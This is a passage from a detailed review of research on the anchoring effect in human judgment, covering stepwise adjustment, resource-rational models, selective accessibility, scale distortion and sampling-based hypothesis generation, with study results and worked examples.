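In most of the studies, participants saw an informative number, such as an expert's forecast of 206 total points in a basketball game, and could move only a limited distance from it. The last digit of their phone number set the limit. In the fifth study, the limit was that digit plus 6, so it ranged from 6 to 15 points. Among people with a limit of 6, 44 per cent moved at least 6 points, compared with 57 per cent of those with a limit of 15.

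Fewer people chose a 6-point move when the limit was 6 than when it was 15. The bonus made this more surprising, because it went to people who got as close to the true score as their limit allowed. With a limit of 6, a forecast of 212 would win if the teams scored 212 or more, but with a limit of 15 it would win only if they scored exactly 212. People with the tighter limit therefore had more reason to move 6 points.

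Epley and Gilovich's loop doesn't predict this. Someone who stops at the first believable score should stop in the same place whatever the limit, unless the limit stops them sooner. People with high limits may have taken the ends of their range as extra anchors. The sixth study dealt with this possibility by showing everybody the same row of scores and removing the buttons under the ones they couldn't choose. The gap was larger than before, with 19 per cent of people moving by at least 5 points when the limit was 5 and 39 per cent when it was 14.

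The seventh study had no limits. Before forecasting the number of hits in a baseball game, people said whether the result would be within a certain distance, again set by their phone number, of the expert's forecast. Those asked about a distance of 1 hit moved 2.82 hits from the forecast on average, and those asked about 9 moved 4.03. But this is much like an ordinary anchoring experiment with a distance as the anchor, so it may show that people anchor on how far to move, which would leave the anchoring itself unexplained.

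The studies with limits are the better evidence because they are preregistered, fairly large and consistent with each other. They show that an irrelevant cue about what counts as a big change affects how far people adjust. They don't show how much of the anchoring in a standard experiment comes from this effect, since the standard question sets no limit. Extremeness aversion could also work alongside stepwise adjustment, by making people quicker to accept a value once they have moved far from the anchor.

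### When stopping early pays

*The anchoring bias reflects rational use of cognitive resources* (2017), by Falk Lieder, Tom Griffiths, Quentin Huys and Noah Goodman, argues that stopping short, which all these accounts treat as a failing, may be the best use of limited time. More thought brings an estimate closer to the truth, but it takes time, and at some point the improvement isn't worth the wait. They call behaviour that balances accuracy against time well "resource-rational".

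Their model represents a person's beliefs as a probability for each possible answer. The person starts at the anchor and considers a small random change. They accept or reject it partly by chance, but are more likely to accept it if the new value is more probable than the current one. After many repetitions, the estimate no longer depends on the anchor and is right on average, given the person's beliefs. If the person stops after a few repetitions, the estimate stays near the anchor.

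The person picks the number of repetitions in advance, to make this total as small as possible on average:

total cost = cost of the remaining error + cost of the time spent

As a simplified example, suppose the anchor is 20 units from the truth and each step of adjustment removes a quarter of the remaining error. A person loses 1 point for each unit of error left at the end and 2 points for each step. The first step removes 5 units of error, so it is worth taking. The fourth removes about 2.1 and is just worth taking, but the fifth would remove only about 1.6. The best plan is therefore to stop after four steps, with an error of about 6.3 units. If the person loses 2 points for each unit of error instead, the best plan is six steps, which leave an error of about 3.6. In both cases the estimate is still biased towards the anchor, but taking more steps to remove the bias would lose more points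 than it saved.

This model differs from Epley and Gilovich's loop because people don't stop when a value looks believable, and they don't need to know which direction is right, since they are less likely to keep a step in the wrong direction. Lieder and his co-authors show that the model can reproduce ten findings from the anchoring literature, including the different effects of payment on self-generated and provided anchors. Fitting known results is easier than predicting new ones, so they also ran experiments.

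*Empirical evidence for resource-rational anchoring and adjustment* (2018) describes two experiments in which people predicted when a man would leave on a bus. They saw the timetable, ten past departure times and the time he reached the stop, then clicked their prediction on a timeline. Each prediction was worth up to 100 points. In some rounds people lost 10 points for each unit of error, and in some they lost 30 points for every second they took, so nothing was left to win after about three seconds. The measure was how far people moved from their starting point towards the true departure time, as a percentage of the distance between the two.

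The first experiment had usable data from 24 participants. It provided no anchor, so Lieder and colleagues worked out the starting point from the pattern of errors. The second experiment had 43 participants, who first said whether the man would leave before or after a given time.

| Cost of time | Cost of error | Moved, no anchor given (%) | Moved, anchor given (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | High | 57.8 | 44.4 |
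| None | None | 43.6 | 30.0 |
| High | High | 42.5 | 32.0 |
| High | None | 19.6 | 24.5 |

In both experiments, people moved furthest when only errors were costly and least when only time was costly. When both or neither were costly, they moved similar, intermediate distances, as expected if people respond to the cost of time relative to the cost of error. Most margins of error are 5 to 11 percentage points, so the order of the rows is more reliable than the individual numbers.

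Röseler and colleagues object that the task is so unlike a standard anchoring experiment that it's hard to say whether the effects are anchoring. The objection is strongest for the first experiment, where nobody provided an anchor. People guessed too late when the bus was nearly on time and too early when it was very late. They may have started from a middle value and adjusted too little, but the delays were partly random. Even the best possible forecaster couldn't foresee the random part, and would also make predictions bunched towards the middle. A person in a hurry might ignore the man's arrival time, which would lower the percentage even if the number of steps stayed the same.

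The second experiment did use a comparative question, and the anchors had an effect. Predictions averaged 12.06 minutes after a high anchor and 10.03 after a low one. But the anchors were as far apart as two successive buses. If that gap was 20 minutes, as in Lieder and colleagues' example, the anchoring index is only about 0.1, compared with Jacowitz and Kahneman's average of 0.49. The experiment therefore mostly measured a general pull towards the middle, and a small anchoring effect.

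The results are also hard to reconcile with the four studies on time pressure, where people answered faster but were no more anchored. Unlike a deadline, a price on each second lets people decide how long to think, and the bus task also rewarded accuracy in half its rounds. An experiment that put a price on time in the standard two-question design, with the usual questions about rivers and redwoods, would help settle the matter.

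Even if the model is right about when people stop adjusting, it doesn't explain why they start where they do. Lieder and his co-authors appeal to the conversational rule that people mention numbers for a reason. That works less well for people who have just watched a wheel stop at 65, since they could start from a rough guess of their own and would usually have less adjusting to do.

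## Testing the anchor as if it might be true

Stepwise adjustment and extremeness aversion both concern what people do once they start to estimate. The psychologists Fritz Strack and Thomas Mussweiler proposed that the anchor has already had its effect by then. In their theory, called selective accessibility, answering the comparative question brings certain facts to mind, and people base their estimate on those facts. If so, an arbitrary number changes what people think about, as a first idea is supposed to do. In the main rival theory, scale distortion, the anchor changes only the number people use to express what they think.

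### From the comparison to the estimate

Strack and Mussweiler, in *Explaining the Enigmatic Anchoring Effect* (1997), use the Mississippi as their example. Someone who doesn't know its length is asked whether it is longer or shorter than 3,000 miles. The person imagines that it is 3,000 miles long and checks whether that fits, perhaps by picturing the river running from the northern border of the United States to the southern one. With an anchor of 200 miles, picturing it crossing Louisiana is enough. Those pictures are still fresh when the person is asked for an estimate, so people given different anchors give different estimates even if they know the same geography.

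*Anchoring Revisited*, a 2014 article, separates two processes in this account. In the first, people test whether the anchor is the true value, mostly by looking for facts that fit it. The second is semantic priming, in which thinking of one thing makes related things easier to bring to mind.

Joshua Klayman and Young-Won Ha had described the first process in 1987 as a positive test strategy. People who want to check an idea look at cases where they expect it to hold. *Selective hypothesis testing* (Sanbonmatsu, Posavac and colleagues, 1998) describes the standard illustration, an experiment by Peter Wason. Wason gave people the numbers 2, 4, 6 and asked them to discover the rule behind them by proposing other sets of three. Many guessed "consecutive even numbers", tried sets like 8, 10, 12, and grew confident because every set fitted. The actual rule was any three increasing numbers. Trying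 1, 2, 3 would have exposed the mistake, but few people proposed a set that broke their own rule.

Klayman and Ha considered positive testing a sensible general strategy, and it suits the comparative question well. Knowing that the Mississippi crosses the whole country is much more useful for judging an anchor of 3,000 miles than knowing that it crosses Louisiana. The second question proposes no particular length, but people answer it with evidence they collected to test one. They have little reason to suspect this evidence because they produced it themselves.

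Strack and Mussweiler set out limits to this account from the start. People who believe the Mississippi is 2,350 miles long will use that figure for both questions, so the anchor shouldn't affect them. People asked to compare its length with 25,000 miles can answer "shorter" without thinking about the Mississippi, because no river is that long.

One result in Jacowitz and Kahneman's 1995 study fits this account better than it fits adjustment. They set each high anchor so that 15 per cent of the calibration group's estimates lay above it. If the anchor had no influence on the comparison, about 15 per cent of the other students should have said that the true value was higher. Chapman and Johnson (1999), in *Anchoring, Activation, and the Construction of Values*, point out that a much larger share did, before anyone had asked them for an estimate that they could adjust. Some of the excess may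 be guesswork, however, because people with no idea of the answer will pick "higher" about half the time.

### Heights, widths and Gandhi's age

In the first of Strack and Mussweiler's three experiments, 32 students compared one dimension of a building with a number, then estimated either the same dimension or a different one. For the Brandenburg Gate, the anchors were 150 and 25 metres. When both questions were about the same dimension, the average estimates were 82.5 metres after the high anchor and 30 metres after the low one. When one question was about height and the other about width, the averages were 45 and 32.3 metres.

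If the number worked just by being fresh in people's minds, it should have affected estimates of both dimensions equally. Facts about the Gate's height don't help much in estimating its width, so selective accessibility predicts a weaker effect when the dimension changes. Each of the four averages comes from only four people, but the difference was significant once Strack and Mussweiler pooled these results with others for Cologne Cathedral.

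The second experiment, also with 32 students, varied the place they estimated. All of them first compared the winter temperature in the Antarctic with either −20°C or −50°C. Some then estimated that temperature, and their estimates moved towards the anchors as usual (−38.8 and −51.5). Others estimated the winter temperature in Hawaii instead, and their estimates were slightly lower after the high anchor than after the low one (22.3 against 23.3). Strack and Mussweiler argue that because facts about the Antarctic plainly don't describe Hawaii, people use them as a contrast. A one-degree difference is weak evidence by itself, but the same reversal appeared when students compared Aristotle's year of birth with an anchor and then estimated Kant's.

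The Gandhi question comes from the third experiment, in which 67 students answered eight pairs of questions at a computer. Some anchors were plausible, and others were absurdly far from the truth. The table shows five of the questions with their absurd anchors. The index is again only approximate because it uses means.

| Question | True value | High and low anchor | Mean estimates | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
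| Gandhi's age | 78 | 140 and 9 | 66.7 and 50.1 | 0.13 |
| Length of a whale (metres) | 33 | 900 and 0.2 | 141.7 and 20.5 | 0.13 |
| Length of the Elbe (km) | 1,165 | 45,000 and 25 | 10,125 and 285 | 0.22 |
| Einstein's first visit to the US | 1921 | 1992 and 1215 | 1928 and 1922 | 0.01 |
| Leonardo da Vinci's birth | 1452 | 1952 and 300 BC | 1633 and 1811 | −0.08 |

Across the eight questions combined, the anchors had a clear effect, and the absurd ones worked at least as well as the plausible ones. This is good evidence that people aren't simply taking a hint from the experimenter, since nobody would read 140 as a hint about Gandhi's age. The results for individual questions are less reliable. Each mean comes from about 17 people, so a few wild guesses could produce the figure for the Elbe, and the Leonardo result went in the opposite direction.

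Strack and Mussweiler were more interested in how long people took. Typical times for the comparative question, converted back from the reported logarithms, were about 7.2 seconds with a plausible anchor and 6.5 with an absurd one. The order reversed for the estimate, which took about 4.4 seconds after a plausible anchor and 6.6 after an absurd one. Selective accessibility predicts this pattern. A plausible anchor makes people think about the object, which takes time but makes the estimate faster. An absurd anchor lets them answer from general knowledge, so they have to start thinking about the object when they reach the second question. People who spent longer on a plausible comparison also tended to estimate faster (a correlation of −0.21), but there was no such link for absurd anchors.

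But if people reject 140 without recalling any facts about Gandhi, selective accessibility doesn't explain why 140 raised their estimates. Strack and Mussweiler suggested that people might adjust from an absurd anchor to the edge of what they find believable. They then doubted this, because taking the first believable value should be quick and the estimates were slow. So although the Gandhi result is evidence that anchoring is robust, it is poor evidence for selective accessibility.

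### Looking for the facts themselves

In their version of the account, Chapman and Johnson propose that an anchor makes people think of the features an object shares with the anchor and neglect the features that set it apart. Someone valuing a bus trip after seeing a low price may imagine a crowded city bus with hard seats and diesel fumes. After seeing a high price, the same person may imagine a touring coach with reclining seats and a bar.

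If people already think of similarities between the anchor and the object unprompted, asking them for more should change nothing, but asking for differences, a form of consider-the-opposite, should weaken the anchor. Experiments found both results, and the second held up with random anchors. Anchoring was also stronger among people who had first elaborated on the object's features, which made those features come to mind more easily. That would be odd if anchoring came from thinking too little, but it makes sense if the anchor influences which of the available facts people consider. The effect of asking for differences is weaker evidence for this explanation, because someone who adjusts from the anchor in steps would also take another step after thinking of a reason to move.

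Mussweiler and Strack looked more directly for the facts that an anchor brings to mind. In one study, people compared the length of the Elbe with an anchor and listed whatever came to mind about the river. Those with a high anchor tended to list things that implied a long river, and those with a low anchor things that implied a short one. Another experiment, published in 2000 in *The use of category and exemplar knowledge in the solution of anchoring tasks*, used a lexical decision task, in which people decide as fast as they can whether a string of letters is a word. Participants first said whether the average annual temperature in Germany was higher or lower than an anchor of either 5°C or 20°C. After the low anchor they were quicker to recognise words like "cold" and "snow", and after the high anchor words like "hot" and "sun".

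The word-recognition result has failed to replicate. In *Failures to replicate a key result of the selective accessibility theory*, Harris, Blower and colleagues (2019) ran four experiments with this kind of test and a fifth with a different method, and found no evidence for selective accessibility in any of them. Röseler and colleagues now describe the account as falsified.

That is too strong. The failures concern the middle of the account, where the comparison is supposed to make facts that fit the anchor easier to bring to mind. They don't rule out that people answer the comparative question by imagining that the anchor is true, and they don't undo the finding about height and width. Harris and colleagues also concluded that the theoretical basis for the word test was shaky, and advised against using it to test the account. Someone could remember a freezing January in Munich without becoming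 any faster at recognising the word "snow". If the test is that weak, the failures count less against selective accessibility, but the original success, which was some of the most direct evidence available, never counted for much in its favour.

*Anchoring does not activate examples associated with the anchor value* reports a different test of the same step, which also came out badly. People compared an object with an anchor and then named an example of the same kind. Selective accessibility predicts that a high anchor will make people think of examples with high values, but high anchors did not have this effect. People who named examples with higher values did give higher estimates, which fits the last step, where people base their estimates on whatever has come to mind. But someone who thinks rivers in general are very long would name a long river and also overestimate the one in the question,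 whatever facts the comparison had brought up. The test is also indirect, because an example of the same kind is not quite a fact about the object itself.

Onuki and colleagues tested anchors without a number. They asked one group whether the average Czech was heavier or lighter than "a very heavy person", asked another group the same about "a very light person", and then asked both for the average weight. The median was 65 kg in both groups, and a second sample showed no significant difference either. Adding a number to the phrase, as in "a very heavy person 150 (kg)", did produce anchoring. They concluded that an anchor needs both a number and a meaning. But the comparison without a number may have required little thought, because people don't have to consider any facts about Czechs to know that their average weight is below that of a very heavy person.

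### A different use of the same scale

In 2012 Shane Frederick and Daniel Mochon proposed that an anchor changes how people use the answer scale, not what they believe. In one of their examples, people give a lower estimate of a giraffe's weight after first estimating a wolf's. Selective accessibility doesn't readily explain this, because nothing about wolves bears on how heavy giraffes are.

In scale distortion, an anchor changes the number a person gives without changing how they picture the object. Suppose someone thinks of a giraffe as very heavy, about as heavy as a large horse or somewhat more, and has to estimate its weight in pounds. They might say 1,200. But if they have just been thinking about a wolf of perhaps 100 pounds, 1,000 pounds seems enormous, and a smaller figure seems enough for "very heavy".

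Bahník (2021), in *Anchoring without scale distortion*, reviews the evidence for this account's distinctive predictions. Anchoring usually disappears when the comparison and the estimate use different scales. Comparing the object with another object instead of a number doesn't shift the estimate, because no number has come up. The comparison can even concern a different object from the estimate. When Mochon and Frederick asked people to compare a price with that of either a camera or a GPS device, both comparisons had a similar effect on their estimates of the camera's price.

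An older result described by Chapman and Johnson points the same way. Daniel Kahneman and Jack Knetsch asked one group of people in Toronto whether they would pay $25 towards cleaning up some lakes, and another group whether they would pay $200. The figure changed people's estimates of how much the average resident would contribute, but not their estimates of the percentage of residents who would pay $100. If hearing $200 had led people to think of their neighbours as generous, both estimates should have risen, but the figure seems to have changed only the answers people gave in dollars.

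The camera result conflicts with what Strack and Mussweiler found for the Antarctic and Hawaii, where changing the object reversed the effect. Bahník and Strack (2016), in *Overlap of accessible information undermines the anchoring effect*, also found that an anchor's effect depends on more than its number. They reasoned that an anchor should lose its effect when the comparison brings up the same facts that the question about the object already brings to mind. Scale distortion gives no reason to expect this, because the number is the same either way.

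The account also has an exception. Estimating a raccoon's weight influences a later estimate of a giraffe's weight, but estimating a tricycle's weight doesn't. Mochon and Frederick say that the objects have to belong to similar categories. But all the weights are in pounds, and if a 50-pound raccoon can make 1,000 pounds seem like a lot, it is not obvious why a 50-pound tricycle can't.

### Twelve questions in between

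Bahník's own experiment relies on the idea that a distortion of this kind should be brief, because the next number a person considers on the same scale should replace the effect of the last one. He recruited 515 people in Prague, but the data files of three were lost. Each person was asked about the sizes of 13 objects, including the Eiffel Tower, the Burj Khalifa and Angel Falls. For each object, a display like a slot machine produced a random number from 1 to 1,000, and participants said whether the object's size in metres was larger or smaller than that number. After all 13 comparisons, they estimated the sizes in the same order, so twelve other questions in metres separated each comparison from its estimate.

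The anchors still affected estimates for every object. Going from the lowest anchor to the highest raised the average estimate by about 234 metres (95 per cent confidence interval 173 to 294), an anchoring index of roughly 0.23. The anchor for the previous object had no detectable influence. The estimate people had just given, which should have distorted the scale most, had a much smaller effect that depended on how Bahník analysed the data. Even that effect might only reflect a habit of giving similar numbers in a row.

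Bahník considers several ways the scale distortion theory could still be right. Participants might have worked out their estimates during the comparisons, while the scale was distorted, and remembered them. But that wouldn't explain why a comparison about a GPS device affected estimates of the price of a camera that people hadn't yet heard about, a finding that is among the best evidence for scale distortion. Participants might also have recalled the anchors when they made each estimate. Or each object might have had its own scale, which is hard to believe because several questions asked for the heights of tall structures.

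These results don't rule out scale distortion elsewhere. Other researchers have replicated the finding that an estimate for one animal influences the next, but in Bahník's data this influence was negligible compared with that of the comparative question. His results also agree with other studies of anchoring after a delay. Mussweiler found in 2001 that a comparison still influenced estimates a week later, although participants had seen no other anchors in between. Sangsuk Yoon and Nathan Fong found that anchors still affected how people valued goods after eight weeks, even with several anchors on the same scale.

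Bahník thinks that selective accessibility fits his results easily, since the facts that people recalled about each object could stay accessible. Anchoring was stronger for objects at the beginning and end of the list than for those in the middle, just as people usually remember the beginning and end of a list best. But people could also produce this pattern by remembering the anchors themselves. Someone who remembers that the slot machine showed 850 for the Eiffel Tower can adjust from 850 a few minutes later. The experiment is strong evidence against scale distortion as the main cause of ordinary anchoring, but it doesn't settle which of the other accounts is right.

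### Watching people's eyes

Nearly all the accounts predict that high anchors lead to high answers, so estimates alone rarely distinguish between them. Yu, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Both Insufficient Adjustment and Selective Accessibility Exist in the Anchoring Effect*, recorded eye movements and pupil size. They reasoned that adjustment takes effort, so people who adjust should have larger pupils and blink less. They expected selective accessibility to direct people's search, leading to more and larger saccades (jumps of the eye from one point to another) and less time looking at the material.

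In the first experiment, 97 students at Tsinghua University answered general-knowledge questions, estimated product prices from pictures and customer reviews, and judged quantities in images. Some saw anchors and some didn't. The results on effort varied by task. In the price task, people with anchors blinked a little less and had larger pupils, though the difference in pupil size missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. In the other two tasks, pupil size did not differ, and people with anchors tended to blink more. The results on search were more consistent. In both the price and quantity tasks, people with anchors made more and larger saccades and spent about a fifth less time looking at the material.

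This faster search is doubtful evidence of selective accessibility. People with an anchor had already answered a comparative question about the same product or picture, so they may have needed less time to look at it again. Selective accessibility concerns which facts people look at, so someone with a high anchor should spend longer on reviews that suggest an expensive product, and someone with a low anchor on reviews that suggest a cheap one. Yu and colleagues compared people who had an anchor with people who had none, and did not report whether the reviews people read depended on the anchor.

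In the second experiment, 31 students answered general-knowledge questions with anchors at three distances from the middle of other students' estimates. With more distant anchors, people took longer, felt less confident, had larger pupils and blinked less. They also "adjusted" more, but Yu and colleagues measured adjustment as the gap between the anchor and the estimate, relative to the anchor. Someone who ignored the anchors would also show a larger gap when the anchor was further away.

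The extra effort with distant anchors is consistent with people adjusting in steps. But Strack and Mussweiler, whose students also took longer to estimate after absurd anchors, attributed the delay to a lack of ready facts. The title of the 2026 study states that both processes exist, which may well be true, but neither experiment separates them. The price task could do so with a small change: the experimenters could sort the reviews beforehand by whether they implied a high or a low price. Eye-tracking would then show whether the anchor influences which reviews people read.

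## How a starting idea limits the hypotheses that come to mind

In the experiments so far, people could see the whole range of possible answers. Someone who starts at 70 miles for the Mississippi knows that 2,000 miles is also a possible length. Explanations don't come on a scale, so a mechanic can only weigh the causes he thinks of. Johannes Kepler began with the idea that planets move in circles. He later tried an oval, rejected it, and worked for another seven years before he tried an ellipse. Dasgupta, Schulz and Gershman (2017), in *Where do hypotheses come from?*, point out that Kepler had failed to think of the right hypothesis, rather than comparing ellipses with circles and preferring circles.

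In research on judgment, people often come close to the correct probabilities when given the full list of hypotheses, but make predictable mistakes when they have to produce the hypotheses themselves.

### Judging from a limited number of draws

Bayes' rule gives the correct probability of a hypothesis given some evidence. To calculate it, you multiply how probable the hypothesis was beforehand by how probable the evidence would be if the hypothesis were true, then divide by the sum of the same products for every possible hypothesis. With three suspects, the sum has three terms. If a patient might have any combination of eight diseases, it has 256. If a photograph contains six objects that you can't see, and each could be any of 1,000 kinds, it has 10<sup>18</sup>.

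Dasgupta and colleagues propose that people think of a limited number of hypotheses, one after another, and use the share that fits as their estimate. For a set of hypotheses H and evidence d:

estimate of P(H given d) = (I₁ + I₂ + … + I<sub>N</sub>) ÷ N

N is the number of draws, and each I is 1 if that draw belongs to H and 0 if it doesn't. If a doctor thinks of ten possible explanations, counting repeats, and seven are stomach complaints, she estimates the probability of a stomach complaint at 70 per cent.

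Each draw starts from the previous one, following much the same rule as Lieder's model of numerical adjustment, but with explanations in place of numbers. The person thinks of an alternative, usually a similar one, and always accepts it if it is more probable than the current hypothesis. If it is a quarter as probable, they accept it a quarter of the time. If they reject it, the current hypothesis counts again as the next draw. This sequence is called a Markov chain because each step depends only on the current hypothesis. People only need to judge how much more likely one hypothesis is than another, which they do better than judging absolute probabilities.

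If the question mentions a hypothesis, people start there. Otherwise they start with one that comes to mind at random, and common hypotheses come to mind more often. As in Lieder's model, the starting point matters most when there are few draws. *The Bayesian Sampler* (Zhu, Sanborn and Chater, 2020) describes an older experiment about the words in four pages of a novel. People estimated that there were more seven-letter words ending in "-ing" than seven-letter words with "n" in sixth place, although every seven-letter word ending in "-ing" has "n" in sixth place. The ending "-ing" gives people a better place to start their search.

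This explains why a list helps. When there are only a few hypotheses, a person soon visits all of them in about the right proportions, wherever they start. The model also explains the self-generation effect, in which people give a lower probability to explanations they thought of themselves than other people do when given the same explanations. People who come up with an explanation pass through several alternatives on the way. Those who are given a good one start there, reject most alternatives and so consider fewer. In an experiment Derek Koehler published in 1994, this gap disappeared when participants could see all the alternatives.

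Listing the hypotheses doesn't prevent every mistake. In her doctoral thesis, *Algorithmic approaches to ecological rationality in humans and machines*, Dasgupta (2019) calls it puzzling that people also make mistakes in problems about balls in urns, where every hypothesis is given. Trouble thinking of hypotheses therefore can't be the only source of bad probability judgments.

### A worked example

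A much simpler example, with invented numbers and not taken from their work, shows how much the starting point can matter. Suppose that a car won't start and that the true probability of an electrical fault is 0.3. The mechanic's successive thoughts are correlated at 0.8. If he is thinking of an electrical fault, his next thought is also electrical with probability 0.86. If he is thinking of something else, his next thought is electrical with probability 0.06. Over a long run, 30 per cent of his thoughts are electrical, as they should be. Counting the starting point as the first draw, his average estimate after N draws is:

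0.3 + (start − 0.3) × (1 − 0.8<sup>N</sup>) ÷ (0.2 × N)

Here "start" is 1 if he begins with an electrical fault and 0 if he begins with anything else.

| First thought | After 5 draws | After 100 draws |
|---|---|---|
| An electrical fault | 0.77 | 0.34 |
| Something else | 0.10 | 0.29 |

A customer's remark about the battery can move the mechanic's estimate from 0.10 to 0.77 if it decides where he starts, even though his knowledge of cars is the same. A mechanic who starts elsewhere has a 78 per cent chance of not thinking of an electrical fault in his five draws. With 100 draws, that chance falls to about 0.2 per cent.

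A mechanic who never thinks of an electrical fault gives it a probability of zero under the formula. Zhu and colleagues argue that raw shares from small samples are too extreme for people to use directly, and suggest that people in effect add some imaginary draws, half inside the set and half outside. Someone who remembers a single throw at a coconut, which knocked it down, doesn't conclude that every throw will. With one imaginary draw on each side, the estimate is two thirds instead of 1. The same correction changes the mechanic's estimates after five draws from 0.77 and 0.10 to 0.69 and 0.21. These estimates are more sensible, but if he hasn't thought of the battery, the correction won't lead him to test it.

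### Chairs and canoes

To test the model on people, Dasgupta and colleagues used a guessing game. Participants imagined that a friend was looking at a photograph and had mentioned one object in it, such as a table. They then estimated the probability that the photograph also contained an object beginning with C. Some got the question in that form. For others, it included typical examples ("a chair, a curtain, or any other object beginning with C") or unlikely ones ("a cow, a canoe, or any other object beginning with C"). The correct probability is the same in all three versions, because "any other object beginning with C" covers everything the examples leave out. Psychologists call this rewording "unpacking".

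The model predicts that typical examples raise people's estimate of the probability that an object begins with C, and that unlikely examples lower it. Someone who starts from a chair finds most alternatives less probable, so they reject many of them and keep counting the chair. Someone who starts from a canoe finds almost any alternative more probable, so they move on at once, usually to an object that doesn't begin with C, because few objects do.

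The mechanic's case works the same way. If a customer suggests a far-fetched electrical fault and the mechanic immediately drops it for something that isn't electrical, his average estimate of the probability of an electrical fault is 0.26 after five draws. The average is 0.30 with no suggestion and 0.77 with a plausible one. An implausible example can therefore make its own category seem less likely than no example would.

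In the first experiment, 59 people had 20 seconds for each question. As predicted, typical examples raised their estimates and unlikely examples lowered them. The second experiment, with 180 people, paired each letter with two different objects, so that the same examples were typical in one scene and unlikely in the other. A cabin and a crosswalk fit a scene with a road, while a cup and a coffee maker fit a scene with a sink. Unlikely examples lowered the estimates in both kinds of scene, so the effect depends on how well the examples fit the scene, not on the words themselves. However, typical examples did not raise the estimates in either kind of scene.

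An earlier study, *Typical versus atypical unpacking and superadditive probability judgment* (Sloman, Rottenstreich and colleagues, 2004), found the same imbalance. Typical examples made no difference to estimates, and unlikely ones lowered them. Dasgupta and colleagues suggest that their participants responded to typical examples because they had a time limit. In their model, the boost from typical examples fades after fewer draws than the drop from unlikely ones, so people with plenty of time would show only the drop. But the boost did not appear in their second experiment, which had the same time limit as the first, so the drop is the more dependable result.

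When people estimate the chance that an object beginning with C is present, naming a canoe as an example can lower their estimate. A drop is more informative than a rise, because rival models have trouble explaining it. In importance sampling, a method from statistics, people draw hypotheses independently of one another and then weight them. Naming a canoe would add one more object beginning with C to the draws, so it could only raise the estimate. *Surprisingly Rational* (2012), by Costello and Watts, uses random errors in recall to explain why people's separate estimates for the parts of an event add up to more than their estimate for the whole, and why the excess grows with the number of parts. These errors tend to raise estimates of small probabilities, and they affect each part separately. But according to Dasgupta and colleagues, this account never predicts a lower estimate with examples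 than without them.

The model also reproduces the weak evidence effect. In a simulated diagnosis, it estimates how likely a gastrointestinal disease is in a patient with fever, nausea and fatigue. Adding that the patient's grandmother had stomach cancer raises the prior probability of stomach cancer from 0.05 to 0.06, which should slightly raise the probability of a gastrointestinal disease. Instead the estimate falls, because the search now starts from an unlikely disease and soon moves to diseases that are not gastrointestinal. Psychologists already knew that people make this mistake, so the simulation did not predict anything new.

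When Dasgupta and colleagues fitted the model to the scene experiments, they left out the assumption that matters most for first ideas, which is that people move to similar ideas. They assumed instead that the next candidate was equally likely to be any object, so successive draws were related only because people sometimes rejected a candidate and kept the current one. This version of the model predicts that people will stick with a first idea for a while, but not that they will favour similar ideas.

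The evidence for that second prediction also comes from a simulation, which used an invented table of diseases and symptoms. Given fever and fatigue, a search that began with a respiratory disease put more weight on respiratory flu than one that began with a gastrointestinal disease. The difference shrank as the number of draws grew. To find out whether doctors behave like this, researchers would have to record which diagnoses the doctors think of, and in what order. Experiments with fault trees (branching lists of possible causes of a breakdown) and chess players come closer to recording this than the guessing game does.

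### Less time and less attention

If people sample fewer hypotheses when they are hurried or distracted, the starting point should matter more, and both effects of naming examples should grow. Dasgupta and colleagues tested hurry and distraction in separate experiments, and each supported only half of the prediction.

In the experiment on time pressure, 62 people had five seconds per question and earned more for answering faster. Typical examples again raised the estimates and unlikely ones lowered them. Dasgupta and colleagues found that typical examples raised estimates more among the faster answers than the slower ones, while unlikely examples lowered them by about the same amount in both. The split between fast and slow answers was not random, and people may answer faster on questions they find easy.

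In the distraction experiment, 69 people had to remember three digits while they answered. The drop from unlikely examples was larger than in the first experiment, but the boost from typical ones was not significantly different. The two groups were recruited separately, so this comparison is weaker than one within a single experiment.

The fitted number of draws fell as predicted, from 230 in the first two experiments to 170 under time pressure and 110 with the memory task. These totals include many repeats, so the number of different ideas is much smaller. But the fit also changed the assumed number of hidden objects, from six to three to two. With two adjustable numbers, the model could hardly fail to match the three average estimates from each of the last two experiments. The drop in draws therefore supports the model less strongly than the direction of the effects does.

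### Carrying a bias into the next question

People often answer several related questions in a row, and starting from nothing each time would be wasteful. In *Amortized Hypothesis Generation*, Dasgupta, Schulz and colleagues (2017) tested whether people reuse their earlier thinking, along with any bias in it. They asked 84 people pairs of questions about the same scene. The first question included typical examples, unlikely examples or no examples. The second never included examples and asked about a category such as "an object starting with a C or an R". Dasgupta's thesis gives the average estimates, on a scale from 0 to 100, for the 78 people in the analysis.

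| Examples in the first question | First answer (C) | Second answer (C or R) |
|---|---|---|
| Typical | 59.4 | 58.5 |
| None | 49.7 | 56.8 |
| Unlikely | 31.4 | 46.4 |

Everyone answered the same second question, so any differences in the last column come from the first question. Unlikely examples lowered the first answer by 18 points and the second by 10. Typical examples raised the first answer by 10 points but the second by less than 2, a difference that chance could easily produce. After typical examples, people on average gave "C or R" a slightly lower probability than they had just given C alone, even though "C or R" must be at least as likely as C.

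Dasgupta and colleagues think the boost from typical examples may have worn off sooner, but the asymmetry is not firmly established. A further analysis in the thesis, which allowed for differences between people and between scenes, found that both effects carried over, with a drop of 7.9 points and a rise of 4.4. In a second experiment with 80 people, the same analysis found effects of about equal size, with a drop of 4.9 points and a rise of 5.4.

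The second experiment also tested whether this was ordinary numerical anchoring, in which someone who has just moved a slider to 31 may give a low answer to whatever comes next. It included pairs of questions with no letter in common, such as C followed by "T or R". For these pairs, the first question's examples had no significant effect on the second answers, and the correlation between the two answers was 0.15, compared with 0.41 for pairs that shared a letter. This is good evidence that the first number doesn't influence all later answers equally. Still, the effect size was 0.42 in one of the conditions without a shared letter, not far below the 0.56 in one of the conditions with a shared letter, so some ordinary anchoring may have contributed.

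The second experiment also tested what people keep from the first question. If they keep the objects they thought of and add new ones, a memory task during the second question should increase the carry-over, because they would think of fewer new objects to dilute the biased old ones. If they keep only their answer for C and add an estimate for R, the memory task should matter most during the first question, where it makes that answer more biased. The carry-over was stronger with the task during the first question (effect size 0.8) than during the second (0.56), which favours the idea that people keep only the answer. When the task came during the second question, people also remembered the digits better if the questions shared a letter, as expected if reusing an answer saves effort.

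In a third experiment, reported in *Remembrance of Inferences Past*, Dasgupta, Schulz and colleagues changed the object the friend mentions between the two questions. People were more likely to reuse their earlier thinking when the two objects tend to appear in similar scenes.

If people do keep only their answer to the first question, the examples limit which objects come to mind during that question, and only a number carries over to the second. Starting from your own estimate for C is a sensible way to estimate "C or R", and the questions without a shared letter don't rule out that people simply adjusted from it. The mistake was already in the first estimate, and people who reuse it can't easily notice because they no longer have the list of objects it came from.

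## Experiments in which a first idea hides better ones

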